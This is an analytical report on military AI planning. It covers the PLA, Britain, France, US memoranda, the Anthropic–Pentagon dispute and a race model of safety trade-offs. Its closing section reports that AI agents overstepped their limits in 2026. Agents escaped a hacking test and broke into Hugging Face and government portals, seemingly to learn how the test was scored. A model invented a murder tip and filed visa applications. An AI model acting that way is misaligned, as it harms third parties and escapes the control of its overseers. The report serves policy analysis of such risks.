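Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors warn about invented facts, hidden backdoors, enemy deception and mistakes so unlike human ones that users might overlook them. Some authors fear "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the algorithm selects. In most of these cases, the AI gives bad advice and a person acts on it. Wang and colleagues found little about AI acting outside anyone's control, or about escalation and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

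They offer three possible explanations. PLA researchers may not take these dangers seriously, they may discuss them only in secret journals, or they may leave them to civilian specialists, some of whom do write about the dangers. These explanations would call for different American responses. Talks between experts could help if PLA researchers aren't interested, but if they are discussing the dangers in secret, American planners might be wrong to think the PLA is overlooking them.

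In an earlier study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory from 2023 and found loss of human control among the risks they acknowledged. This differs somewhat from what Wang and colleagues found, partly because they relied heavily on technical journals, where an engineer improving a drone's target detection has little reason to discuss losing control of AI. Rong and Hu's article also appeared during the period that Wang and colleagues covered, so the subject received at least some attention then.

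China's official position is that people must stay in control. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in late 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement covers who may give the order, but doesn't address a system that acts without one.

### Judging a rival from its paperwork

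Suppose an American analyst wants to know whether the PLA is close to letting an AI agent plan its fuel deliveries. A speech by Xi could show that AI logistics is a priority, and an article in *PLA Daily* could show that officers are supposed to care about it. A journal paper could show that an engineer has tried a method on simulated data. A request for proposals would show that a unit has a budget, and a contract award would show that a company has been hired. None of these would show that the agent works or that a real supply unit trusts it.

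Speeches and national plans are the easiest sources to find. They are useful for predicting spending, because officials who want promotion follow the leader's priorities. However, CSET calls high-level plans poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and some critics dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

Military newspapers teach and persuade as well as report. *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) appeared in a *People's Navy* series meant to explain intelligent warfare to sailors. Such an article shows what the navy wants its personnel to believe, and editors may leave out embarrassing weaknesses.

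Journals cover technical problems more openly, but outsiders can easily misread them. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including Baidu's. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day, a loss of 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) argued that the newspaper had misunderstood the underlying paper because it was so badly written, and that the paper described no experiment with Baidu's model. Wang and colleagues often had only abstracts to work from, which makes this kind of mistake more likely. They found many concepts for faster kill chains and cooperating machines, but no evidence that any were in use.

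Purchase notices are harder to dismiss because they involve money. The PLA's requests are surprisingly explicit, probably because it wants bids from commercial firms that have never worked for it. Many are for help finding American ships and submarines, so US planners can learn from them what the PLA thinks it lacks. Most of the contracts are small and run for three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, but they had no access to secret requests. They also don't cite individual notices, and the documents are no longer online, so readers can't check the quotations.

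Contract awards are better evidence than requests, since a request may attract no suitable bidder. A September 2025 CSET report used 2,857 award notices. But an award doesn't show that the product arrived or that anyone used it.

According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but it couldn't verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen. China's defence ministry didn't respond to questions, Taipei Times (2025) noted. Later, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reported requests to deploy commercial language models. This evidence makes it very likely that PLA units are trying out such models, but it doesn't show that the PLA as a whole has adopted them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in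 PRC Military and Public Security Systems* says that some powerful institutions remain sceptical.

Procurement notices are therefore the best public guide to what the PLA may use in the next year or two. They are nearly useless for tracking work on AGI, because nobody seeks bids to develop it on a six-month contract. To study AGI plans, analysts have to rely on speeches and essays, which are the weakest sources, or on secret intelligence.

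Nouwens concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. She suggests watching China's civilian decision-making systems as a proxy, since they would probably succeed before a military version did. Wang and colleagues propose checking how often ideas from PLA journals later appear in exercises and operational units. If one idea in three reached a unit within five years, for example, analysts could give the idea in a new paper a one-in-three chance of doing the same, instead of treating every paper as a warning or ignoring them all.

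### Britain: many bodies, and a civilian tester

Three outsiders led Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025: Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary-general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a Russia specialist. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The review made greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the conventional forces. The most prominent project is a "digital targeting web", planned for 2027 at a cost of about £1 billion. Much like the PLA's kill chains, it would let a drone find a target and pass it to whichever ship, aircraft or gun was best placed to hit it.

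The UK Ministry of Defence divides its work on AI among several bodies. The Defence AI Centre helps the armed services adopt it, UK Defence Innovation buys new technology from companies, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research and gives scientific advice. The think tank behind *Global Strategic Trends* looks decades ahead for planners across the ministry. A small net assessment office was set up in 2022 to serve the defence secretary directly, but its studies are not public.

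None of these bodies appears to have frontier AI as its main subject. The review places AI beside robotics, quantum technology and engineering biology, and its recommendations are mostly about getting AI into service faster. The civilian AI Security Institute tests frontier models and works with Dstl on the risks. This gives the ministry access to some of the best testing in the world without building its own, but warnings have to pass from one department to another. If the institute found that a new model could break into fuel depots, someone in the Ministry of Defence would have to decide which depots to protect first, and that person's identity isn't public.

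### France: one agency, and some novelists

France has put most of its military AI work in one agency. In 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, created AMIAD, the ministerial agency for defence AI, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. It reports directly to the minister, unlike the Pentagon's AI office. AMIAD develops AI itself and coordinates other people's work. It has researchers near Paris and engineers in Brittany.

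AMIAD's purpose is to promote the adoption of AI, with a strong emphasis on independence from foreign suppliers. France has a classified supercomputer for military AI, and in January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement giving the armed forces access to models from the French company Mistral. These measures guard against a foreign government or company cutting off access to a model, a risk American planners seldom have to consider. They don't address the risk that a model misbehaves, which a French model could do as easily as an American one.

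In 2019, France's Defence Innovation Agency announced the Red Team Défense, a group of about ten science-fiction writers and illustrators who imagined threats that could arise between 2030 and 2060. The university PSL ran the programme, and officers and scientists checked the stories for plausibility. In one published scenario, people live in "safe spheres" that filter reality to suit each person, and the army has to evacuate a city whose inhabitants no longer agree on what is happening around them.

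Novelists can describe a danger without giving its date or probability, so they can include things that a panel of engineers would rate too uncertain to mention. The danger in the safe spheres scenario doesn't depend on a hostile army, and most of the harm comes from a product that people like. But a planner can't tell which of two vivid stories deserves the money. AI was one of many themes, and other published scenarios dealt with pirates, biological warfare and energy shortages. The programme ended in 2023. The ministry kept some scenarios secret, and there seems to be no public list of decisions that any of the scenarios changed.

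France does treat frontier AI as a separate problem, but outside the armed forces ministry. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry. French testing is therefore closer to the security services than British testing is. However, INESIA began as a network of existing public bodies and has published far less about particular models than the British institute.

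### How Beijing and Moscow read Washington

Foreign analysts have to interpret American documents in much the same way. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Less than three weeks later, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, analysed the memorandum in detail. The paper isn't government policy, and no official Chinese assessment of similar detail seems to be public.

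The Fudan analysts think Washington is building up "state capacity" in AI. They connect the memorandum with the voluntary testing framework, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the export controls that Washington briefly put on Anthropic's newest models. They argue that together these let the government see new models earlier and give it more control over who may use them. They expect access to depend increasingly on a country's or company's relationship with Washington, so that AI spreads in blocs. They also note that NSPM-11 makes foreign AI a priority for American spies and tells officials to share the findings with allies. They think Washington could then use those findings to win other governments over to American positions.

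This reading is well informed, but much of it relies on American news reports and experts, so it has the same gaps. It may also make the policy look more coherent than it was, since the agencies fought over who would test models. The Fudan analysts do notice some of the confusion, pointing out that the NSA kept using an Anthropic model while the Pentagon was trying to remove the company's products.

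They worry most about a crisis. Military AI has no mature equivalent of the channels that nuclear powers use to prevent misunderstandings, and they fear that faster analysis could make a local incident look like a signal of war. The memorandum allows for a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how much human oversight American forces will keep. American analysts have the same difficulty with the PLA.

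Other Chinese academics put more emphasis on cooperation. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection from Tsinghua University, welcomed the agreement Xi and Trump made in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. One essay compares the American and Chinese paths to AGI. Since 2019, the Tsinghua centre has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, so its authors know the American debate well and are probably more favourable to talks than the PLA is.

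There is much less public evidence from Moscow. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) mostly repeated the American press release. The Russian state outlet added, without a quotation, that Trump would consider anyone who kept saying "artificial intelligence" an enemy. An earlier Sputnik headline, from 12 October, cited a deputy foreign minister as saying that Russia was concerned about the new term. It is not publicly known whether Russian military planners see "super intelligence" as a slogan or as a claim about what American systems can do.

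## How planning against adversaries changes the priorities

Suppose an AI agent can plan fuel deliveries in the Pacific faster than officers do now, but testers need four more months to find out how it handles false data. An official who worries mainly about China will focus on American ships getting fuel later than they could during those months, while one who worries mainly about the agent will focus on the ships that might run out of fuel if it fails. Both concerns are valid, but each official is likely to underrate the other's.

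### What each side believes

Planners who focus mainly on adversaries point out that rivals have their own budgets, plans and AI laboratories. The PLA has openly sought software that can find American ships, and it won't wait for American tests to finish. A country can usually repair a faulty system, but if it adopts a decisive technology too late, it may already have lost a war. A safety review is therefore incomplete unless it considers the risk of delay.

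People who worry mainly about the AI itself reply that nobody fully understands how frontier models work, including the companies that build them. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one error can appear on a thousand networks at once without any help from an enemy. Deploying a system before a rival does is no benefit if its operators can't control it. Rivalry also gives both sides a reason to skip tests.

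Most officials hold some of both views. The disputed claim is that planning against adversaries makes a government put less effort into testing and restraint. Nobody can observe what the US government would have done over the past two years without China, so the best available test is to compare what it wrote and funded as its emphasis changed.

### Two presidential memoranda

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained most of the memorandum's rules for agencies. In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*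 (2026).

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute to test at least two within 180 days | Not covered |
| Testing systems that agencies use | Realistic tests before any "high-impact" use | NSA and intelligence director to propose standard methods within 120 days |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including removing people from nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
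| Speed | "Responsible speed" | Newest models available "without delay" |
| Vendor conduct | Agencies to share information about risky contractor systems | Agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy |

NSM-25 required the institute to check before release, among other things, whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour by itself. The Energy Department had to complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and both bodies had to report to the president every year. NSPM-11 contains no such duties and isn't addressed to the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. Other arrangements partly fill the gap, since the order Trump signed three days earlier covers models' hacking ability and CAISI tests models under its own agreements. But the instruction to look for autonomous misbehaviour and the annual reports are gone.

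The framework set strict rules for a limited group of the systems that agencies use themselves. Before a high-impact use, such as releasing software that lets AI rewrite code and spread by itself, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. If the system failed, the agency was not supposed to use it. NSPM-11 is broader but vaguer, requiring all AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. How this requirement works in practice depends on the standard methods, which were due for White House review on 3 October. Agencies have to publish those methods only "where appropriate".

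The plainest difference is that Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, has a shorter list of prohibitions than Biden's framework. Biden's framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties unless it was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people. It also barred them from removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 mentions neither rule. The memorandum leaves sensitive matters to a classified annex, and the Pentagon has separate nuclear policies, so the omission doesn't show that Trump has allowed a machine to launch nuclear weapons. But outsiders can no longer point to a public rule on either subject in the president's main document on military AI.

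Biden's rules may also have been weaker in practice than on paper. Breaking Defense noted in 2024 that an agency's chief AI officer could waive some or all of the safeguards in writing, with a review at least once a year. Agencies had until April 2025 to start following the minimum practices, and by then Trump was president, so it is unknown how well the rules would have worked.

*Speed Over Caution* (2026), a short commentary in the Small Wars Journal, interprets NSPM-11 as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of supporting constitutional rights in words only. NSPM-11 never uses the word "safety", but it directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control, which safety researchers would recognise as their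 own subject.

Rivalry can't fully explain the change in priorities, because both NSM-25 and NSPM-11 cite it. NSM-25 warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", and it had its own classified annex on countering adversaries' AI. Biden's officials feared China but still wrote nine prohibitions, because they thought trustworthy systems would help the United States compete. NSPM-11 instead says that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy". So the priorities changed less because officials noticed a rival than because they decided safeguards made it harder to compete with one.

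### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth had already made that decision explicit in the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January. In its most quoted line, he asks staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intended. In an office, it can also mean getting every department to agree, and Hegseth may have meant this, since the surrounding paragraph is about learning speed and adoption rates. If he meant the research sense, he accepts that some military AI will pursue the wrong aims, which is a much larger concession than accepting untidy coordination. Either way, he doesn't estimate the two risks, and he applies one rule to very different systems. The strategy covers both office assistants and AI agents for "kill chain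 execution", and the case for haste is much stronger for the assistants.

The strategy's measures of success will probably have more effect than that sentence. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy and update their systems. The AI office also measures how much people use each system and what it does for the mission, and future funding is to depend mainly on these figures. The memo sets no measure of failures or near misses, so managers will learn to hurry even if they never think about China. If the manager of the fuel agent delays it for four months of tests, every monthly report will show the delay, but none will record an accident that the tests prevented.

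Hegseth also told the AI office to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Testing may still be possible, because a company may have shown the government the model before release. But the voluntary framework for this early access covers only hacking, and the Pentagon's standard method for assessing its own models isn't due until June 2027. Until then, each office has to decide for itself what to test in the time available.

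A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so it now matters much more whether a requirement is law or policy. The board can't waive the assessments Congress ordered in section 1533, but it could waive most of the Pentagon's own rules.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic had been an early supplier of frontier models to classified networks, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Talks broke down in late February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

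The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine what the armed forces may do. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker might restrict halfway through, and a company that vetoes two uses this year could veto a third next year. Officials also said that law and policy already covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits were unnecessary.

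Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans, and AI can now assemble it into detailed profiles of millions of people, which no staff of human analysts could do. On weapons, the company said that today's models weren't reliable enough to attack without human supervision, and it offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. It also objected that the government had threatened to treat it both as a security risk and as so essential that it could be compelled to supply its product.

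The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make the rules in the long run. A democracy shouldn't have to rely on a company's conscience, and another supplier might have none. But Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how reliable its model was, and a buyer that punishes a supplier for describing a product's limits will hear about fewer of them. The label is the hardest part to defend. The NSA obtained exceptions to keep using the company's models, which would make little sense if they endangered military networks.

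NSPM-11 later made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) tells contractors to expect the policy to become contract terms, and highlights the instruction to drop companies with a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy.

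The same clause thus covers both a hostile state and the firm that built the system. This is sensible protection against sabotage, since an enemy who took over the vendor's update service could switch off the fuel agent in wartime. But if the vendor's engineers find that the agent has started to evade its controls, they must get permission before stopping it, even though they are the people best able to do so. Agencies could solve this by agreeing an emergency procedure with each vendor in advance, which the memorandum neither prevents nor requires.

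### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI and added foreign AI systems to its work.

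In Britain, research on misbehaving AI did not decline after the institute changed its name. The institute kept testing whether models could act autonomously, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The new name may have protected this work by making it easier to defend to ministers who cared about security and to Britain's American allies.

The American change went further. Under NSM-25, the old institute had to address discrimination and human rights as well as weapons, but the first two subjects were later dropped. CAISI also spent part of its small budget on studying rivals. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, found among other things that attackers could hijack agents built on those models much more easily than agents built on American ones. This safety finding is useful to anyone who runs such an agent, but CAISI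 looked for it because the models were Chinese. In both countries, the changes more clearly hurt studies of bias and other social harms than work on dangerous capabilities.

### Money and staff

Three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon can afford to fill the other seven. Even at $250,000 a year per post, which is a high guess, the full division would cost $2.5 million a year. That is about 0.02 per cent of the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026, and 1.25 per cent of the $200 million for AI and automation alone.

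GAO found in the same October review that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026, Military Times reported. It also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the results may not hold for the rest. The GAO director in charge pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

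Some of this weakness is older, so the race with China does not explain all of it. The responsible-AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, while Biden was still president. That November the DoD Inspector General reported that delays in issuing basic documents had left the AI office's role unclear to the rest of the department. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that Hegseth also cut the whole civilian workforce by about 78,000 posts, or 10 per cent, in 2025. A general hiring freeze would leave posts empty in any office.

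Even so, a 10 per cent cut doesn't explain a 70 per cent vacancy rate. Officials linked the vacancies to the AI office's reorganisation. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the same reorganisation was helping the office move much more quickly. The reorganisation sped up the work its leaders wanted but delayed work on responsible AI.

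The cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, are larger and easier to trace to a decision. The office checks whether weapons work before troops get them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number had recovered only to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number of programmes it oversaw fell by about 35 per cent, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office also abolished its directorate for emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space.

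GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, including programmes they lacked the expertise to oversee. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with what Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) called "undocumented shortfalls". GAO didn't identify a case where this had happened, though a smaller testing office is also less likely to find one.

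Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he explained the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because a soldier without a defence against drones is in danger while that defence is being tested. It works best for equipment whose faults show quickly and harm few people. It applies poorly to an AI agent that works well for months and then fails everywhere at once, because the acquisition risk Hegseth accepts in buying it later becomes operational risk.

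### Why a rival can make safeguards look expensive

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term "securitisation" for a process in which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and both then treat it as a reason to set ordinary rules aside. The January strategy follows this pattern closely. In it, Hegseth describes a race for military dominance, tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and creates a board to waive rules.

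The theory explains how such a claim works, but not whether it is true. Britain's leaders in 1940 also set ordinary rules aside, and they were right about the threat. People who warn that AI could kill everyone are securitising it too, and they may also want governments to take exceptional powers. A planner can usefully check whether each suspended rule slows the response to the threat. A rule on buying computers may slow it, but seven more people in the responsible-AI division seem less likely to.

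In the security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950, a state that arms for its own defence makes its neighbours less secure, they arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Frontier models meet the second condition because they are dual-use.

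If the United States used AI to track China's mobile nuclear missiles to get better warning of an attack, China could reasonably fear that the United States was preparing to destroy them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries that doubt their ability to strike back might build more weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that AI can speed up decisions and so raise the risk of unintended escalation. MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by threatened sabotage, is meant to manage the dilemma that defensive measures can look like preparations for an attack. It does so by making threats explicit, but it doesn't remove the dilemma.

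### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the link between rivalry and safety mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is c − s. The fastest team wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster hurts everyone.

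A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

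s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ / e

The leader knows this, so it can't safely choose more than Δ / e. Suppose the lead is 0.2:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams' capabilities are the same in all three rows, and only their feelings about each other differ. This is the clearest illustration of how treating rivals as adversaries could do harm even if every team understands the danger.

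The same formula also supports the opposing argument. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, so a country that is further ahead can be more careful. Export controls and guarded model weights might extend the lead that much. But if they also doubled the enmity, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make the race more dangerous. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each has to leave some margin for safety. When all capabilities are known, two closely matched teams can see how close they are and cut safety to win. In their model, with two teams and strong enmity, full information lowers the winner's average safety by a third. Senator Banks's request for better intelligence on Chinese AI models may be wise for other reasons, but this result suggests it might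 not calm the race.

The model has one race, one winner and no treaties, whereas armed forces adopt AI in many small steps and can talk to each other. It also assumes that safety measures always slow adoption. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO thinks responsible practices help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. One reason is that withdrawing a faulty system and starting again takes time. Where GAO is right, the model doesn't apply, and officials who skip tests to beat China are simply making a mistake.

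### The missile gap

In the model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 but believes its lead is only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The United States made this kind of error about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites. Historians now think the true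 number was about four, which was fewer than America had.

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce if their leaders gave missiles priority, but readers took it as a forecast. Nikita Khrushchev had decided to build only a few of the first missiles, which were expensive and slow to fuel, and to wait for a better design. He still boasted about them in public because bluffing cost less than building more. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could always suppose that the missing missiles were somewhere else.

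Estimates of China's AI are prone to the same mistakes. A statement that China "could" train a model of a certain size within two years is about chips and electricity, and isn't evidence of what Beijing has decided to do. Chinese companies have reasons to boast, American companies have reasons to believe those boasts when asking Washington for help, and satellites can't see a model. Classified intelligence may be better than the public record, but it also produced the figure of 500.

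Worst-case estimates can also be too low. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Analysts who had learned from that error were more inclined to overestimate the Soviets in 1958. Planners can guard against both errors by assessing a rival's capacity separately from its intentions and by checking old estimates. In 1958 almost no evidence could have lowered the estimate, so planners should also ask what evidence would lower theirs.

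### What the adversary framing gets right

Hostile use of AI is already happening. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that AI had done most of the work. Outsiders haven't been able to verify many of the details, but AISI's tests make the general claim easy to believe. The attackers didn't need a superhuman model or a loss of control. A defence ministry that waited for safety researchers to settle their arguments before preparing for such attacks would be failing at its main job.

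Emil Michael argues that the Pentagon has long used too little AI, and the complaint is fair. Annett and Giordano (2026) connect this point with the January strategy in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Organisations notice accidents more readily than missed opportunities. They hold an inquiry when a new system kills someone, but they don't investigate the deaths that an unbuilt system would have prevented. A strategy that makes officials justify delay can correct for this, provided they still have to justify haste.

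Security concerns have also led to government action that safety concerns alone have not. The Trump administration disliked regulating AI and set up a testing framework only because of Mythos's hacking ability. NSPM-11 directs the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI, including against "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The help may include vetting staff, sharing intelligence and making data centres harder to break into. Few AI companies could defend themselves against a major intelligence service without it. A committee that is worried about an enemy is also much more willing to fund tests of models' nuclear knowledge.

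The argument about being first deserves the most weight and the most care. If someone is going to build extremely powerful AI, it is reasonable to prefer that it be a government that answers to voters and courts, and a comfortable lead would give that government time to test. But a lead makes people safer only if whoever holds it gives some of it up by slowing down. Hegseth's strategy predicts that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and has no plan for using the lead for anything except going faster. The AI executives who called for a slower pace in September 2026 wanted to use some of the lead now, and Trump rejected the idea.

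### Measures that serve both purposes

Planners can make a lot of progress without settling which danger is greater, because many precautions help against both.

| Measure | If an enemy attacks | If the system itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | A rival can't steal the model | Copies stay where operators can shut them down |
| Testing agents with false data | The enemy may supply the false data | A broken sensor may supply it |
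| Recording what agents do | Staff can spot an intruder using an agent | Staff can spot an agent exceeding its orders |
| Keeping officers who can plan by hand | They can work if the enemy disables the agent | They can work if operators switch it off |
| Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons | An enemy can't trigger a launch by deceiving a machine | A machine's false alarm can't trigger one |

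Biden and Xi agreed on the last measure despite their countries' rivalry, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, cites their agreement in calling for an international framework. NSPM-11's definition of incident response covers both enemy attacks and technical malfunctions, so one team can practise for both. The steering committee could also prepare for both, since its duties cover human override as well as adversaries' AI.

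Planning against adversaries still conflicts with planning against runaway AI over who should learn about a problem. If American engineers discover that a common way of training models makes them hide their mistakes, telling Chinese laboratories would make everyone safer from runaway systems, but it would also help China build better weapons. The two approaches also conflict over when to stop, because officials can disagree about whether an unfinished test is a warning or a delay. Someone has to decide these cases individually, preferably someone whose budget doesn't depend on speed alone.

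Monitoring should be easy to prioritize, since intruders and faults can both do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. Yet KJZZ reported that three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

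## How defence bodies respond when the danger comes from the AI system itself

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered other people's computer systems without permission. The incidents involved neither direction by a hostile state nor stolen models. Defence and intelligence officials had mostly prepared for foreign or criminal attackers, so the incidents tested how useful that preparation is when the attack comes from an American product.

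### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident began on 11 July, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to its August technical report, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. It then moved to contain them. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An analyst who began by asking which government would gain from the attack would be unlikely to guess that motive.

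OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says they broke into several US government websites too. The Associated Press used the weaker word "probed", which could mean looking for weaknesses without getting in. It reported that this happened over the summer and that OpenAI disclosed it in late September, hours before pausing the training of its latest models.

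According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies often disclosed such incidents to governments and the public weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

Two incidents involving Anthropic's models did less harm but have clearer timelines. In one, a model being tested submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website, but the department processed none of them. In the other, a model invented a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted it to a website collecting information about the case, but a spam filter blocked it before detectives saw it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) and TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* give the dates for both.

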